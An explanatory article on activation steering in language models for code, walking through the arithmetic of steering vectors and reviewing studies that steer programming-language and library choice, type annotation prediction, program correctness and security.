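# Steering vectors for code generation in language models

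## Activation steering and the terms needed to measure it

A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to a language model's internal activations while the model is producing text. This changes what the model writes without changing its trained weights. Researchers have built steering vectors for refusal, sentiment, flattery and many other behaviours. Steering vectors for code make a model answer a question with a program, favour one programming language over another, or write code with a desired property. Oddly, one search found hundreds of vectors, all at right angles to one another, that made the same chat model reply in code. To understand this result, one needs to know where in the model the vector is added, and a few measures of length, angle and probability.

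### From a prompt to the next token

The models are transformers that produce text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a single character. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) divides the process into five steps. A tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens and gives each a number from a fixed vocabulary ("cat" might become 1777). The model looks up each number in a table to get a vector, called the token's embedding. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. The model then turns the result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and a sampling rule picks one. The model adds that token to the end of the text and repeats the process.

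Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. A token's activation at a given layer is the list of numbers that represents it there. This list has the same length at every layer. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon, a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation.

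Each layer adds its output to the activation rather than replacing it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named the running total the residual stream. It consists of the token's embedding plus the output of every layer so far, and each layer takes its input from it by a linear operation. A layer's output therefore stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some parts of a model do this. A vector that a researcher adds at layer 10 enters the same sum, so later layers can use it, but they may also cancel some or all of it.

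The last step is a dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds up the results. For example, (1, 2) · (3, 4) = 3 + 8 = 11. The model stores one vector U for each token in the vocabulary, and *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) gives the score of token w, called its logit, as the dot product of the final activation with the vector for w. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total.

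A toy model with two-number activations and three tokens shows the arithmetic. Its stored vectors are (0, 1) for "The", (1, 0) for "def" (the word that opens a function in Python) and (0, 0) for "Sure". If the final activation is (1, 2), the logits are 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the model will most likely start a sentence of prose. The toy model omits the rescaling that real models apply to the activation before computing the logits. The calculation uses only the activation at the last position of the text, because only that position has access to all the preceding text.

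### The steering operation

Steering changes an activation h into

h' = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α, the steering strength, is an ordinary number. In the toy model, take v = (1, 0) and α = 2. The activation (1, 2) becomes (3, 2), the logit of "def" rises from 1 to 3, and its probability rises from 0.24 to 0.71. In practice the addition usually happens many layers earlier, and the remaining layers process the altered activation in ways that no such simple sum can predict.

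The rule has hardly changed since its early days, and *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) still states it in this form, but the way of finding v has changed. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) froze a small GPT-2 model and, for each of a set of English sentences, adjusted a random vector by gradient descent until the model reproduced the sentence from only that vector and a start marker. They repeated this search from eight random starting points for each of 64 sentences, and for 63 of the sentences all eight vectors worked. So early work had already found different vectors with the same effect, although in a check on 20 sentences the vectors for one sentence lay much closer to each other than to those for any other.

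Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, computed v without the search. Their method, activation addition, runs the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and uses the difference between their activations as v. Adding a wedding vector to GPT-2-XL at the best layer raised the share of completions containing wedding words from about 2% to more than 90%. Because the difference between two prompts also reflects many of their accidental details, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged it over many pairs to reduce the effect of those details. Each pair used the same multiple-choice question with different answer letters, and they tested the method on seven behaviours, including flattery and refusal.

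Steering a model requires choosing a vector, a layer, the token positions and a strength. *Implementing activation steering*, a beginner's guide, explains the options with short code examples. Published work shows little agreement on these choices. For example, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, steered only the final token position, while Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026), in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, steered every token position.

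| Work | Source of v | Positions | Layer | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subramani and colleagues | gradient descent, one vector per sentence | first, or all | 6 or 7 of 12 worked best | set by the search |
| Turner and colleagues | one pair of prompts | from the first position | 6 was best for weddings in GPT-2-XL | usually below 15 |
| Panickssery and colleagues | average over many pairs | all after the prompt | 13 in the 7B model | mostly −2 to 2 |
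| Jorgensen and colleagues | average of target texts minus average of general texts | final token | 3 in GPT-2 Small, 25 in Llama 2 7B | 60 and 3 |
| Rahman and colleagues | average over contrasting prompts | all | chosen for each task | 1 to 4.5 in a test of strength |

The evidence that middle layers work best is somewhat mixed, though many papers repeat the claim. Subramani and colleagues got almost perfect sentences from the middle of the network and very poor ones from the embedding or from the point just before the final step. But the wedding vector worked best at layer 6 of 48 and had some effect even at the first layer. The safe course is to try every layer on examples kept apart from the final test, as Rahman and colleagues did.

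The strengths in the table are not comparable with one another, because α multiplies v and the size of the push therefore depends on the length of v. A push that is large relative to one model's activations may also be small relative to another's. However, there is an upper limit on useful strength in each setting. Rahman and colleagues found that stronger steering increased use of the target plotting library, but beyond a moderate strength the programs became repetitive or broke off unfinished. Panickssery and colleagues kept to small multipliers because large ones degraded the text.

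### Prompting and fine-tuning as alternatives

The obvious way to get code from a model is to prompt for it, which changes the input tokens. A steering vector instead changes the activations those tokens produce. Turner and colleagues point out that α can take any value, whereas a word is either in the prompt or not, and that the vector takes up no space in the model's context window. But steering, unlike prompting, requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial interfaces do not provide.

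Fine-tuning changes a model's weights through further training. Turner and colleagues consider it more flexible than steering, and they doubt that steering can teach a model a skill it lacks. Fine-tuning takes more compute, though not always much more. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples in ten minutes on two GPUs, and made a steering vector in less than five minutes on one.

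Steering can also be combined with prompting. In a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, Panickssery and colleagues measured the average probability of answers that accept modification by the developers. It was 0.57 with no intervention, 0.79 with a system prompt asking for such answers, 0.83 with the steering vector alone and 0.93 with both. When they tested the flattery vector the same way, the score fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60. Success with one behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the same method will work for another, including code generation.

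### Concepts as directions

All of this work assumes that a concept corresponds, at least roughly, to a direction in activation space. If there is a direction for code, moving any activation along it should make code more likely, whatever the prompt. Turner and colleagues assume that the direction for a feature stays approximately the same across a broad class of inputs. They take the success of steering as evidence for this assumption, since adding the vector causes the change in the text.

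That inference is sound, but it shows only that the model's output responds to this vector. Other vectors might work equally well. Braun separates a weak version of the hypothesis, that some features are approximately directions, from a strong version, that all or nearly all of them are. He considers the strong version almost certainly false for transformers. He also reports that steering vectors that work on average can have no effect, or the opposite of the intended effect, on particular prompts, and he suspects that a straight line is too simple a model of many behaviours.

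### Length, angle and projection

If concepts are directions, we can measure how far a steering vector v points along one by comparing v with a target direction d, a vector of length 1. There are two common ways to get d. One is to average the activations on examples of code, subtract the average on examples without code, and scale the result to length 1. The other is to take the gradient, the direction in which a small change in activation raises the odds of code fastest. These two directions can differ, so a claim about "the coding direction" is unclear unless it specifies which one is d.

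Take v = (3, 4) and d = (1, 0). The norm of v, written ‖v‖, is its length: the square root of 3² + 4², which is 5. The dot product v · d is 3. The cosine similarity is the dot product divided by both norms, 3 / (5 × 1) = 0.6. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles (orthogonal vectors) and −1 for opposite ones. The projection of v on d is the length of v's component along d:

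projection = ‖v‖ × cosine = 5 × 0.6 = 3

A negative value means that the component points against d.

Doubling the steering strength changes the vector added to the residual stream from (3, 4) to (6, 8). Its norm rises from 5 to 10 and its projection from 3 to 6, but its cosine stays at 0.6. Cosine and projection are easy to confuse, and the difference matters here because a long vector at a wide angle to d can have a larger projection than a short one in the same direction as d.

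Two orthogonal vectors can both point partly along a third. For example, (3, 4) and (4, −3) are orthogonal, since 12 − 12 = 0, but their projections on d = (1, 0) are 3 and 4. A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,096 mutually orthogonal vectors. Two random directions in such a space typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so even a cosine of 0.3 is far larger than chance would give.

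### Log-odds and KL divergence

A steering vector's effect can be measured by how it changes the model's output probabilities. For an outcome with probability p, the log-odds are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). A probability of 0.5 gives log-odds of 0, 0.8 gives 1.39 and 0.2 gives −1.39. In the toy model, steering raised the probability of "def" from 0.24 to 0.71. Its log-odds rose from −1.13 to 0.87, an increase of exactly 2, which equals the increase in its logit.

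This is why log-odds are better than probabilities for measuring a push. The same push of 2 in log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.88 but a probability of 0.01 only to 0.07. A researcher who looked only at probabilities might conclude that the vector barely worked on the second prompt, when the model had just started out much less likely to write code.

Unlike log-odds, which describe a single outcome, KL divergence compares two whole distributions, P and Q. It is the sum over all tokens x of P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)), where P(x) and Q(x) are the token's probabilities under the two distributions.

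KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) ln [P(w) / Q(w)]

If P is the steered toy distribution (0.26, 0.71, 0.04) and Q is the unsteered one (0.67, 0.24, 0.09), the divergence of P from Q is 0.47. Swapping P and Q gives 0.45, so the order matters. If a second steering vector gave (0.27, 0.69, 0.04), the divergence of P from that distribution would be below 0.001, and the two vectors would be practically interchangeable for this token, though the following tokens could still differ.

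### Three things called coding behaviour

Work on steering and code uses these measures for at least three aims. The broadest is to make a model answer in code at all, for example with a Python class where it would normally write a paragraph or refuse. One can score this by reading the outputs and counting the programs, or by the log-odds of code at the first token of the reply. The second score is exact and takes little compute, but it requires a list of tokens that count as the start of code, and it misses replies that open with a polite sentence before giving a function. The search that found the hundreds of orthogonal vectors used readings of the outputs and the KL divergence from a vector already known to produce code.

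A narrower aim is to steer which language or library a model uses when it writes code, such as Python or C++, or one plotting package over another. Rahman and colleagues measure success as the share of outputs that use the target language or library, as judged by a second language model, Qwen3-32B. They acknowledge that this does not fully measure the code's correctness or quality.

The third aim is code with a particular property. *Steering*, a set of course notes by Loftus, Gandikota and Troitskii (2024), describes work by Francesca Lucchetti and Arjun Guha on type annotations, which mark a value in a program as, say, text or a whole number. Lucchetti and Guha started with programs for which the model predicted the right annotation. They renamed variables and made other edits that preserved the program's meaning until the prediction failed, then tried to restore the right prediction by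 steering. Each missing annotation has a known right answer, so the score is accuracy. The correctness of a whole program is usually scored by whether it passes a set of tests. A C++ program that does not compile would fail every test, but a judge that checks only the choice of language would still count it as a success.

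## Steering the choice of programming language and library

When a coding request names no programming language, a model usually answers in its default language. *Steering Conceptual Bias via Transformer Latent-Subspace Activation* (Sharma and Raman, 2025) measured these defaults by giving five models 84 coding problems that named no language and collecting 25 answers to each. Python was the most common language for three models, with 59.5% to 77.4% of the total. Qwen2.5-14B mostly used Julia, a language for scientific computing. C++ never exceeded 4.8% of any model's total. The paper gives contradictory figures for the smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B. One passage puts Python at 70–80% of the answers on nearly every problem, while another puts Java at 76.2% overall.

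Much scientific software is written in C++, so it can be a nuisance when a model defaults to another language. Users can simply add "in C++" to the prompt. Steering is another option, and it also tests whether the choice of language corresponds to a direction in activation space.

### Building the vector from matched prompts

There are several ways to compute such a vector. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) lists logistic regression, principal component analysis and the difference in means, and gives the last as the most widely used. Rahman and colleagues also use the difference in means. To steer a model from Python to C++, their recipe has six steps:

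1. Write two matched sets of prompts, one for C++ and one for Python.
2. Run the model on every prompt and record the activations at each layer.
3. For each prompt and layer, average the activations of the final K tokens.
4. Average these over each set to get the means μ₊ (C++) and μ₋ (Python), and subtract: v = μ₊ − μ₋. This gives one vector per layer.
5. Take validation prompts that mention neither language. Add αv at one layer at a time, let the model write its answers, and keep the layer and strength that give the most C++.
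6. On new prompts, add αv at the chosen layer to the activation of every token during generation.

Step 3 uses the end of the prompt because only the last tokens have access to the whole request. In place of step 6, *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering* (2024) describes adding vectors for type annotations to the last token only.

Suppose that activations have three numbers and K is 2. The last two tokens of one C++ prompt have activations (1, 4, 1) and (3, 6, 1), which average to (2, 5, 1). A second C++ prompt gives (2, 1, 1), and two Python prompts give (0, 3, 1) and (0, −1, 1). Then

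v = μ₊ − μ₋ = (2, 3, 1) − (0, 1, 1) = (2, 2, 0)

The third number is the same in both sets, so it cancels. With α = 1, a neutral prompt with activation (0, 2, 1) moves to (2, 4, 1), among the C++ prompts. With α = 4, it moves to (8, 10, 1), far from anything in the data.

So in this recipe, α = 1 is exactly the step from the average Python prompt to the average C++ prompt. Rescaling v breaks this correspondence. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) first scale v to length 1, so α is the length of the push. They then search strengths from 0.2 to 4 for a Qwen model but only from 0.05 to 1 for Llama models, because the two families' activations differ in length.

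### Different vectors from the same prompts

Suppose the first number in the toy example tracks the language and the second tracks prompt length. If the C++ prompts are longer, perhaps because C++ function headers state the type of every argument, the vector (2, 2, 0) points as much towards long prompts as towards C++.

Two other methods give different vectors for "C++" from the same four prompts because they treat the second number differently. The first principal component of a set of points is the direction along which they vary most. For the toy activations it is (0.23, 0.97, 0), which is mostly prompt length, since length varies more than language does. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to distinguish the two sets by their activations, and its weights form a vector. The linear classifier that leaves the widest gap between the toy sets has weights along (1, 0, 0), because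 the first number separates the languages perfectly and the second does not. The mean difference has a cosine of 0.85 with the principal component and 0.71 with the probe's weights.

The probe's vector is the best of the three at recognising C++ prompts, but it is not necessarily the best for steering. How well it classifies depends on the activations at one layer, whereas its effect on the text depends on how all the later layers process the added vector. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes the best method overall as "not yet fully clear". Hsu and colleagues compared vectors from mean differences and from logistic regression on 11 tasks, using a fixed strength, and found that the better method depended on the model. The mean difference scored 75.9 out of 100 on average in Llama-3.1-8B, against 74.3 for logistic regression, but in Llama-3.2-1B it scored 46.8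 against 55.1. The forum post *Steering LLMs Behavior with Concept Activation Vectors* also reports using probe vectors to make a model write about code in the style of a Python expert.

Accidental differences between the prompt sets can weaken steering considerably. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, tested this on ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark released in January 2025. They computed each concept's vector by subtracting the average of all the concepts' means from that concept's own mean, once with a natural mix of topics and once with about 90% of the examples from a single group of topics. With the skewed examples, the vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 2. Removing the topic component from the vector raised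 the score to 0.583.

Using the same programming problems for the Python and C++ prompts helps keep topic out of the steering vector. If the C++ prompts were mostly about sorting and the Python prompts mostly about data analysis, the vector would encode topic as well as language, and the steered model might write code for the wrong task.

### Three models and five pairs

Rahman and colleagues tested the recipe on CodeGemma-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They steered between Python and C++ and between four pairs of libraries:

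- PyTorch and TensorFlow, for neural networks
- Matplotlib and Seaborn, for charts
- NumPy and CuPy, for numerical arrays (CuPy runs them on graphics processors)
- STL and Boost, for general programming in C++

For the library pairs, the team used ChatGPT to write 100 prompts requesting the target library, 100 requesting the other library and 100 mentioning neither. For Python and C++, they used 162 prompts from MultiPL-E, a benchmark with the same problems in many languages, and made neutral versions by removing the function header and other clues to the language. They used half of the prompts to choose the layer and any other settings, and the other half for the final test. Qwen3-32B judged the outputs.

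Without steering, the models mostly responded to neutral prompts with common choices such as Python and NumPy, and rarely used C++, Boost or CuPy. Adding the vectors shifted the outputs of all three models substantially towards the target language or library. The effect was strongest in CodeGemma-7B, where steering often determined the choice almost completely. It was also strong in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, though more so for common targets than for rare ones. It was weaker and less consistent in Llama-3.1-8B.

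The team then ran a harder test in which the prompt asked for one option while the vector steered towards the other. Steering often overrode the request. It worked best towards PyTorch, TensorFlow, Python, STL and NumPy, and less well and less consistently towards Boost, Seaborn and CuPy. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B showed the strongest effect in this test and also the largest difference between steering directions.

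A vector can override an explicit request partly because of how it is built. The two sets of prompts differ in the requested language, so v may represent "the user wants C++" rather than anything about C++ code itself. Adding v to the activations would then be much like giving the model a second instruction. The result would be just as useful, but we would draw different conclusions from it about how models represent programming languages.

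With only 50 test prompts per library condition, a share of 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so small differences between models or targets could easily be due to chance. The large shifts are too big for sampling error to explain. The judge checked only the choice of language or library, so the results of Rahman and colleagues don't show whether a steered model still solves the problem.

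They also report no control vector with the same norm but a different direction, so they cannot rule out that any large push would move a model off its default. Steering towards Python provides partial evidence against this. At a given layer, the vector towards Python is the vector towards C++ with its sign reversed, so the two have the same norm. If a push merely disturbed the model, steering towards Python should also have made it switch away from Python, and it did not. A random vector would be a better control, and Hsu and colleagues used one in a test of C++ described below.

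### Why rare targets are harder

The difference between common and rare targets may largely reflect their starting log-odds. Adding 4 to a library's log-odds would raise its share of the outputs from 30% to 96%, but from 0.5% to only 22%. Rahman and colleagues report shares of outputs, so their results don't show whether steering changed the log-odds of common and rare targets by different amounts.

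Neutral prompts are also a poor test of steering towards Python when a model already writes Python nearly every time, because steering can barely increase its use. Prompts that ask for C++ are a fairer test, and common targets did better on those too.

Another possible reason is that the paired libraries overlap. Seaborn is built on top of Matplotlib, and programs that use it often import Matplotlib too. CuPy copies most of NumPy's interface, so the same calculation can look nearly identical in both. Programs that use Boost normally use the standard library as well. The activations for the two sides may therefore be close together, which would make v short and the push small for a given α. A yes-or-no judge would also have trouble with a program that uses both libraries.

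Finally, the models have probably seen far less code that uses Boost and CuPy, so they may be worse at continuing such a program once they have started it, and no choice of α would fix that. I expect the log-odds to explain most of the gap on neutral prompts, but measuring them at the line that imports the library would show whether they do.

### Strong pushes and broken programs

Raising α to reach a difficult target soon damages the code. In the test on Matplotlib and Seaborn, CodeGemma-7B produced repetitive and unfinished programs. The toy example suggests why. Since α = 1 covers the whole distance between the two averages, α = 4.5, the highest strength Rahman and colleagues tried, overshoots by three and a half times that distance. The later layers then receive activations unlike any that normal text produces.

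The method for choosing the layer does not guard against this, because it also counts broken programs in the target language or library. It would be safer to run the programs generated from the validation prompts and choose the strength that gives the most working code in the target language.

Code may also break at lower steering strengths than prose does. Hsu and colleagues asked models to return two edited versions of a text and one exact copy in JSON, a strict data format that other programs can read. They tried 40 fixed strengths for each model. Many strengths large enough to change the style of ordinary text also broke the format. A missing bracket also stops a C++ program from compiling, so a strength that works for an essay could easily be too high for code.

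### One neuron in the last layer

Sharma and Raman steered towards C++ without contrasting prompts. They looked for a single neuron, one of the units inside a feed-forward network, whose weights favoured the token "CPP". They passed each neuron's weights through the model's output step to get a probability for every token, then divided the probability of "CPP" by the average probability of the neuron's top 100 tokens. In Llama-3.2-3B, the neuron with the highest ratio was in the last of the 28 layers.

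They then raised that neuron's activation by a fixed amount. A neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector of output weights to the residual stream, so this is ordinary steering with a vector from the model's weights. The share of answers in C++ rose from less than 10% on each problem to nearly 100% on almost all of them. Raising a neuron for "Python" had the same effect for Python.

The neuron may affect the choice of language because it is in the last layer, where a change acts almost directly on the scores of the next token. Models usually open a code block with a tag that names the language. If steering changes this tag to C++, the model will probably continue in C++ because the tag is now part of the text. Choosing a language may therefore require steering at only one or two tokens, whereas a property such as correctness depends on choices throughout the program.

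The method was fragile, as the best neuron and the best size of push varied with the model and the wording of the prompt. Sharma and Raman also did not test whether the steered programs worked. The steered C++ program they print as an example is meant to solve a set of linear equations, but it would not compile because it uses a variable outside the loop that declares it. The unsteered Python version also has a serious error, since its main loop never uses the right-hand side of the equations, so the faults in the C++ program cannot all be attributed to steering.

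Their second method, G-ACT, returns to differences between C++ and Python activations. It sorts the differences into a few clusters instead of averaging them all into one vector, and trains a probe at each layer to choose a cluster for each new prompt. In Llama-3.2-3B the prompts formed four clusters, one of them made up of simple tasks such as sorting and binary search. This hints that the shift from Python to C++ differs slightly between problems.

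G-ACT raised the probes' average accuracy from 40.5% to 55.6% in that model, and from 6.3% to 19.1% in Llama-3.3-70B. These figures measure how often the probes picked the right cluster, not how often the model wrote C++, so they cannot support the paper's claim that the method reliably steers the language of the output.

### A test that also scores the programs

Hsu and colleagues provide better evidence on correctness and controls. They used problems from LeetCode, a programming practice website. They used a nonlinear probe called a Recursive Feature Machine to derive their vectors from 200 prompts, half asking for C++ and half for Python. They multiplied a vector of length 1 by α and added it after every layer and at every token. They chose α from 20 values using ten problems and tested it on 50 others that mentioned no language.

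GPT-5 mini gave each answer one point for a correct C++ program, half a point for a faulty one and zero for an answer in another language. The table gives the totals out of 100 for the three smaller models. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning, trains a small addition to the weights, here on ten solved problems.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, no language named | 1 | 0 | 0 |
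| Steering with a fixed strength | 57 | 56 | 51 |
| Steering with a varying strength | 66 | 60 | 54 |
| LoRA | 68 | 63 | 53 |
| Asking for C++ in the prompt | 70 | 65 | 57 |

Because of the half points, the score is the average of two shares:

score = (share in C++ + share correct in C++) / 2

A model that always wrote C++ and never solved a problem would score 50. Qwen2.5-7B's score of 57 means that at least 57% of its answers were in C++ and that between 14% and 57% were correct. For Llama-3.2-1B, the share of correct programs could be as low as 2%. Steering clearly changed the language, since the unsteered score was close to zero, but it may have produced few working programs. These figures also depend on a language model's reading of the code, since the programs were not run.

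Hsu and colleagues ran a control that was missing from the library tests. They replaced the probe's vectors with random ones of length 1 and searched the same strengths. The random vectors raised the score by only 1 point on average over four models, compared with 57 for the probe's vectors. When the strength is fixed, the effect therefore depends heavily on the vector's direction, not just its size.

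The result changes when the strength can vary. In the contextual method, the activation itself sets the strength:

h' = h + (c · [h, 1]) d

Here d is the steering direction, [h, 1] is the activation with a 1 appended, and c is a list of numbers that the researchers train on ten solved problems. This raised the average LeetCode score from 57.0 to 62.5. But random directions in place of d gave the same 62-point gain over the unsteered model as the probe's directions.

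The formula amounts to a small trained layer, so this result does not mean that a random steering vector can produce C++. The vector c has one more entry than the activation, and the researchers train a separate c for every layer of the model. Training can set when to push along d, how strongly and with which sign, so it can use a direction that has no effect at a constant strength. The result is still striking because it shows that the additions that lead to C++ need not lie along the direction that best distinguishes C++ prompts.

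For this task, the probe and LoRA both led to C++ answers, but their directions were nearly orthogonal. The average absolute cosine between them was 0.02 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.04 in Llama-3.1-8B, close to what two random directions would give. However, LoRA also learns when to apply its direction, so this is not a comparison between two fixed steering vectors.

### Steering compared with asking

Prompting for C++ scored 6 to 13 points higher than steering with a fixed strength in all three models in the table, though with 50 test problems the smallest gap could be chance. We can't tell from the scores whether the prompt made the models write C++ more often or write better C++.

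AxBench gives a broader comparison because it covers concepts from many topics. Its score from 0 to 2 combines how well the text expresses the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. Xenos and colleagues found that prompting scored 1.05 in Qwen3-8B and 1.03 in Gemma-2-9B. Steering with the mean difference scored 0.41 and 0.48, and the unsteered models scored 0.15 and 0.17. These scores are averages over all concepts, so they are limited evidence about code in particular, but they are consistent with the LeetCode result.

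Better vectors have narrowed the gap between steering and prompting. A method from Xenos and colleagues removes directions that the target concept shares with other concepts, and it raised the score in Gemma-2-9B to 0.84. In the same model, steering beat prompting at expressing emotions: a plain mean-difference vector scored 78.9 out of 100, and the prompt scored 76.7. Prompting probably has its greatest advantage where a few words specify the target exactly, as "in C++" does.

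Steering also takes more work than prompting. Hsu and colleagues needed about 65 minutes per task on one GPU to find a fixed strength for Llama-3.1-8B, because the model had to write full answers at each of the 20 strengths. Learning a varying strength took just over three minutes. For someone who only wants a C++ program, it is simpler to ask for one in the prompt. Steering is useful when the prompt cannot be changed or specifies something else, as in the tests with contrary requests.

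## Steering type prediction, correctness and security

A model steered to write C++ may still write a program that fails. Several groups have therefore tried to steer properties of the code itself, such as whether its type annotations are correct, whether it passes a set of tests or whether it is free of security flaws. Because the model writes code with or without the vector in these experiments, the contrasting examples have to differ in the chosen property and little else.

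### Restoring a mispredicted type

Python and TypeScript let programmers annotate a value with its type but do not require it. In *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, Lucchetti and Guha studied how five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters predict missing annotations. The model sees the program before and after the missing annotation, so it can use the way later lines treat the value. The paper's first version, *Activation Steering for Robust Type Prediction in CodeLLMs* (2024), set up the task the same way.

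Each contrasting pair consists of a program that the model annotated correctly and an edited version, with the same meaning, that it annotated incorrectly. The edits included renaming variables, classes and built-in types, and deleting other annotations. In one Python program, an argument called `config` had the type `dict`, a lookup table. After the argument was renamed `__tmp0`, the model predicted `Repository`, an invented type.

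For each layer, they subtracted the activations of the edited programs from those of the originals, at the last token before the annotation, and averaged the differences over hundreds of pairs. They then added the vectors at five adjacent layers, which worked better than using one or three layers. On 100 edited TypeScript programs per model, steering in the later middle layers restored the right type in 50% to 60% of cases, and in up to 80% when the edits only renamed types.

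The test set contained only programs the model had got wrong, so accuracy started at zero and could only rise. The experiment does not show how many correct predictions the same vector would make wrong. But a random vector did far worse, so disturbing the model is not enough to produce the gain.

The vector also does more than favour a common answer. No type was the right answer for more than four of the 100 test programs, so a push towards any single type could fix at most 4% of them. The right type also varies across the pairs subtracted to make the vector, so whatever is specific to one type mostly averages out. The right answer therefore has to come from the model's own processing of each program.

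Lucchetti and Guha conclude that the models have a robust mechanism for predicting types, which stays inactive when names are misleading, and that the steering vector activates it. They also note that the original files are in the training data of most of the models. Steering may therefore work partly by helping a model recall a file it has seen. Programs written after the models were trained would be a better test.

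The vector mostly corrected predictions that would have caused a type error, and did not make predictions more precise. A wrong answer can still be a valid type, such as `any`, which TypeScript accepts almost everywhere, or `dict` where the original had the narrower `Config`. Across 70 combinations of model, language and kind of edit, steering corrected fewer predictions where more of the wrong types already passed the type checker (r = −0.69).

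### One vector for Python and TypeScript

Lucchetti and Guha also tested vectors built from TypeScript programs on Python, and vectors built from Python programs on TypeScript. In all five models, these vectors worked nearly as well as ones built from the same language. The two languages differ in syntax but treat types similarly, so the result suggests that the models represent what the languages share about types in a similar form.

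However, both sets of pairs used the same kinds of edits, so the common component might be a contrast between meaningful and meaningless names rather than anything about types. The test also compares only the vectors' effects, and two vectors can have the same effect while pointing in different directions.

Steering beat prompting in this task, unlike in the C++ tests. Prompts with two solved examples of edited programs almost always restored fewer types than the vector did. The comparison is somewhat unequal, since the vector drew on hundreds of pairs. The model also has to infer what the examples have in common, so a plain instruction to ignore the names and look at how each value is used would be a stronger baseline.

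### A direction for correct programs

A type annotation is often a single word, but a program passes its tests only if all its parts work together. Even so, *On LLMs Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) contrasted correct and incorrect programs for the same tasks and found a representation of correctness in the activations of four models.

*Interpreting Code Correctness in Language Models through Activation Steering*, a 2026 ICML paper, makes the stronger claim that a one-dimensional subspace of the residual stream mediates correctness. It tests two Qwen2.5-Coder models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on MBPP+, a set of short Python problems. Adding the direction raised pass@1, the chance that a single generated program passes all its tests, by up to 15.6% in the smaller model and 11.0% in the larger one. Subtracting it lowered pass@1 by up to 12.9% and 11.7%, respectively.

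The increases are better evidence than the decreases, because almost any strong steering will break some programs. But these are maximum changes, and the abstract does not specify whether the test problems were separate from those used to find the direction and choose its strength. If they were not, the increases would overstate the gain on new problems. It is also unclear whether 15.6% is in percentage points or relative to the starting score. A starting score of 60% would rise to 75.6% in the first case and 69.4% in the second.

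Even a gain on new problems would not show that correctness depends on only one dimension, since other directions might work too. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tests other directions, but on factual questions instead of code. It derived a direction from 200 questions and used it to steer Qwen2-7B on 617 others. The learned direction had an effect of 9.1 percentage points, compared with −0.8 for a random direction and −0.3 for a direction orthogonal to the learned one. Neither control differed significantly from zero. This is good evidence that the learned direction matters, but the experiment tested only one of thousands of orthogonal directions.

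### One security vector for several languages

Security is easier to contrast than correctness because a security flaw often lies in a single line. In *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026) built their vector from pairs of code snippets, one with a flaw and one with the flaw repaired. They put both versions in one prompt, labelled (A) and (B), and asked the model to choose. They appended each answer in turn, recorded the activation at the answer letter, and subtracted the activation for the insecure choice from the activation for the secure one. Shuffling the labels removed the difference between the letters themselves.

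The security vectors from different languages were similar. At layer 15, the cosine similarity between the Python and C++ vectors was 0.85 to 0.95 in five models, and between Python and Java it was 0.58 to 0.88. These values are far above chance in spaces of 2,048 to 4,608 dimensions. The Python security vector was much less similar to a vector for correct Python code, with cosines of 0.02 to 0.44.

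Wendlinger and colleagues then used one vector, built from 50 Python pairs, for every language. They added it at one layer, usually 12 or 13, to all tokens of the prompt and the reply. The main test, CodeGuard+, has 91 programming prompts in Python, C and C++. They ran each generated program against its tests and checked it with two static analysers, which look for known flaws without running the code. A program counted as secure only if neither analyser flagged it.

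| Model | Passed tests: unsteered → steered (%) | Passed and secure: vector subtracted (%) | Passed and secure: unsteered (%) | Passed and secure: vector added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9 → 53.1 | 31.6 | 33.0 | 34.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.9 → 78.8 | 50.6 | 49.7 | 52.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 73.2 → 76.5 | 37.1 | 44.2 | 48.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 80.3 → 84.4 | 47.3 | 52.8 | 60.3 |
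| CodeLlama 7B | 68.1 → 65.7 | 42.9 | 42.1 | 48.2 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 73.0 → 72.9 | 42.2 | 45.5 | 46.4 |

The share of programs that were both working and secure rose in all six models, by 4 percentage points on average, though the gain in StarCoder2 was within the noise between runs. Subtracting the vector lowered this share in four models and raised it slightly in Llama 3.1 and CodeLlama.

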